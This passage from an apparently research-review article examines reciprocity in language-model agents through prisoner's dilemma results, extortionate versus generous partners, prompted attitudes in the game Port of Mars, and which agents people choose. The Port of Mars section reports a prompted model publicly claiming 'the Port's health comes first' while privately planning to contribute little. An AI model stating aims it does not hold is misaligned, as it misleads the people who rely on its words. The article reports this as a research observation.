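|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

These rates don't account for the model's own last move, but a tendency to repeat its moves can't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model cooperated in almost every first round, so if it had repeated itself, it would have kept cooperating with defectors. Instead, it cooperated after only 4.5% of its partner's defections. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22%) than after its partner cooperated (14%).

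Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators and the newer Gemini models grudge-holders, because the Gemini models cooperated even less often than the Claude models after a defection. But neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger ever cooperates immediately after a defection. They differ only once the partner returns to cooperation, so the partner that defects once would be a better test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older result in which GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three other early models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, rarely defected first against partners that moved at random.

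The last round reveals more about motives. The two Gemini models in the table cooperated with many of their partners for nine rounds but never in the tenth, as a selfish strategist would. People cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds, according to Affonso. The Claude models cooperated in 57% to 59% of them, and probably more often with cooperators, since the average includes partners that had been defecting. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end. A model that followed tit-for-tat as a rule of thumb would also cooperate in the last round.

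The leading models played each scripted partner only once per game, so small differences between them mean little. Affonso also found large changes between generations, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

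Jung and colleagues tested models against four partners that adapt, two extortionists and two generous, in 30-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows how much more often a model cooperated with the generous partners than with the extortionists. It also shows how much less often the model cooperated after its partner had defected on it than after mutual cooperation. This second measure keeps the model's own last move fixed at cooperation, so it is half of the partner effect.

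| Model | Generous minus extortionate | CC minus CD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The first three are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners, while ordinary instruction-tuned models comply passively. I would put more weight on the individual results than on the group averages, because there are only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones, all small, and Olmo's results are closer to Gemma's than to Qwen's.

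A high score on the first measure doesn't mean a model plays well. The stronger extortionist opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection. Always cooperating with it earns about 1.8 per round, while always defecting earns 1. A selfish agent that looked far enough ahead would cooperate with both kinds of partner and score zero.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests that it ignored later rounds. It estimated the probability p that its partner would cooperate, calculated that cooperating was worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This treats the partner as unaffected by the agent's moves, which is the same mistake that selfish learners make early in training. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's score on the first measure rose to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous partners,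 while Llama's hardly changed. Qwen's reciprocity therefore seems to depend on thinking about later rounds, although the reminder may also have hinted that it should cooperate.

Models can also write a complete strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. When Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies played its aggressive ones, each side cooperated about 30% of the time. The rate for each side was 63% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2.5% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The cooperative strategies thus cooperated almost exactly as often as their aggressive opponents did, as tit-for-tat would. But the models were asked to write cooperative strategies, and they might play differently if they chose each move themselves.

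### Attitudes assigned by prompt

Some researchers tell a language model what attitude to take. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) does this in Port of Mars, a game in which five players run a settlement. Each round, the players divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and gathering resources for themselves. They can also play "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. If the infrastructure fails, the game ends and everybody loses their points.

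All five players were copies of gemini-1.5-flash-002. The prompt explained Social Value Orientation and gave each player an angle from −15° to 60°. The player at −15° spent about 3 units of time a round on the infrastructure and played dirty cards at 60% of its opportunities. The player at 60° spent about 7 units, played dirty cards at 20% of its opportunities, and finished with about 4 points, compared with 10 for the player at −15°.

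The model evidently understood the angles, but the experiment measures how well it follows an instruction, so any preference it has without one is still unknown. Slumbers and colleagues also didn't measure whether players treated a co-player differently after it had helped or harmed them. The game could be used to test this, because players offer each other trades and can reject them. A tester could have one player offer unfair trades for several rounds, then fair ones, and see whether the others reject its fair offers more often than identical offers from another player.

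Slumbers and colleagues also compared the model with people by prompting it with four cultural outlooks. The model's groups ranked in the same order as the human groups in their use of dirty cards. But spending on infrastructure ranged from 13 to 34 units across the model's groups, while the human groups all spent about 50. The prompts may have exaggerated how differently such people behave.

Other models may not follow such instructions. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, at every payoff scale. This may be because the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect suggests one who helps the police. Claude and Gemini behaved as told at most scales but did the opposite when no payoff was above 1.

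A model's statements are also weak evidence of reciprocity. As leader in Port of Mars, the −15° player told the others that "the Port's health comes first", while it privately planned to contribute as little as possible. A test of reciprocity should therefore score actions and use statements only to suggest explanations.

### Looking for a change in attitude

Even a clear partner effect could come from a strategy, a belief or an attitude. A more direct test is to have the agent divide points between itself and a partner, once before they play together and again afterwards. The partner never learns about these choices, and the two don't meet again. Sharing therefore brings the agent no later reward, and the partner has no next move for it to predict.

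*Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2016) separates people's general regard for others from how that regard shifts with information about a particular person's intentions or past behaviour. An agent with a fixed linear attitude would make the same choices whatever it learned about its partner. One whose attitude had changed would give more to a partner that had been kind and less to one that had not.

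An inequity-averse agent could produce the same result without any change in attitude. If its partner exploited it during the game, it will have fewer points and may keep more for itself to catch up. The tester can prevent this by giving both players the same total before the second set of choices. The tester can also include a partner that a random device forced to defect, since an agent that responds to intentions should treat that partner better than one that chose to defect. Even then, what looks like a change in attitude may be an agent with a fixed rule of favouring kind partners revising its belief about this one, as in Levine's model.

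Jung and colleagues ran a similar test with reputations, in which models played a single round with a stranger whose past moves they could see. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who had good records than with those who had bad ones. Telling models that their own move would go on a public record raised cooperation by only 12 points, so concern for their own reputation probably doesn't explain most of the difference. But a good record may have prompted the models to cooperate without their having any regard for the stranger. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more on strangers with perfect records than on those with slightly worse ones.

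Another approach is to compare how well models with and without reciprocity predict the agent's behaviour. *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2007) modelled people in repeated negotiations as weighing both the desire to reward or punish the other side's past actions and the later consequences of their own. This model predicted people's choices better than models without reciprocity and models based on game-theoretic equilibria. The same comparison would work for an artificial agent, but a good fit would not show that the agent calculates in this way, since a different model might predict its choices equally well.

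### Which agents people choose

An agent that will interact with people should also be tested on whether they want it as a partner. McKee and colleagues ran three studies in which 501 people played Coins with trained agents. The agents had a fixed Social Value Orientation of 0° or 45°. For half of the agents, random moves replaced an average of half the chosen moves, which made these agents less competent. Participants rated each agent's warmth and competence.

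In the third study, 301 people each played one short game with one agent, then chose to play again either with that agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent, while perceived competence made no clear difference. Warmth and competence ratings together explained about 24% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 10% for the score they had earned with the agent. People therefore cared about more than their score, although their warmth ratings may partly reflect how much they already liked the agent.

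Comments in the first study suggest that some people reciprocated even when they didn't need to. Some reported feeling guilty about taking coins from the agents at 45°, and one person tried not to take many. Others were furious with the selfish agents. But none of the agents changed its attitude in response to what people did, so the studies don't show whether people would prefer a reciprocating partner to one that is always kind. A reciprocating agent would protect itself better, but a person who took one of its coins by accident might find the agent cold.
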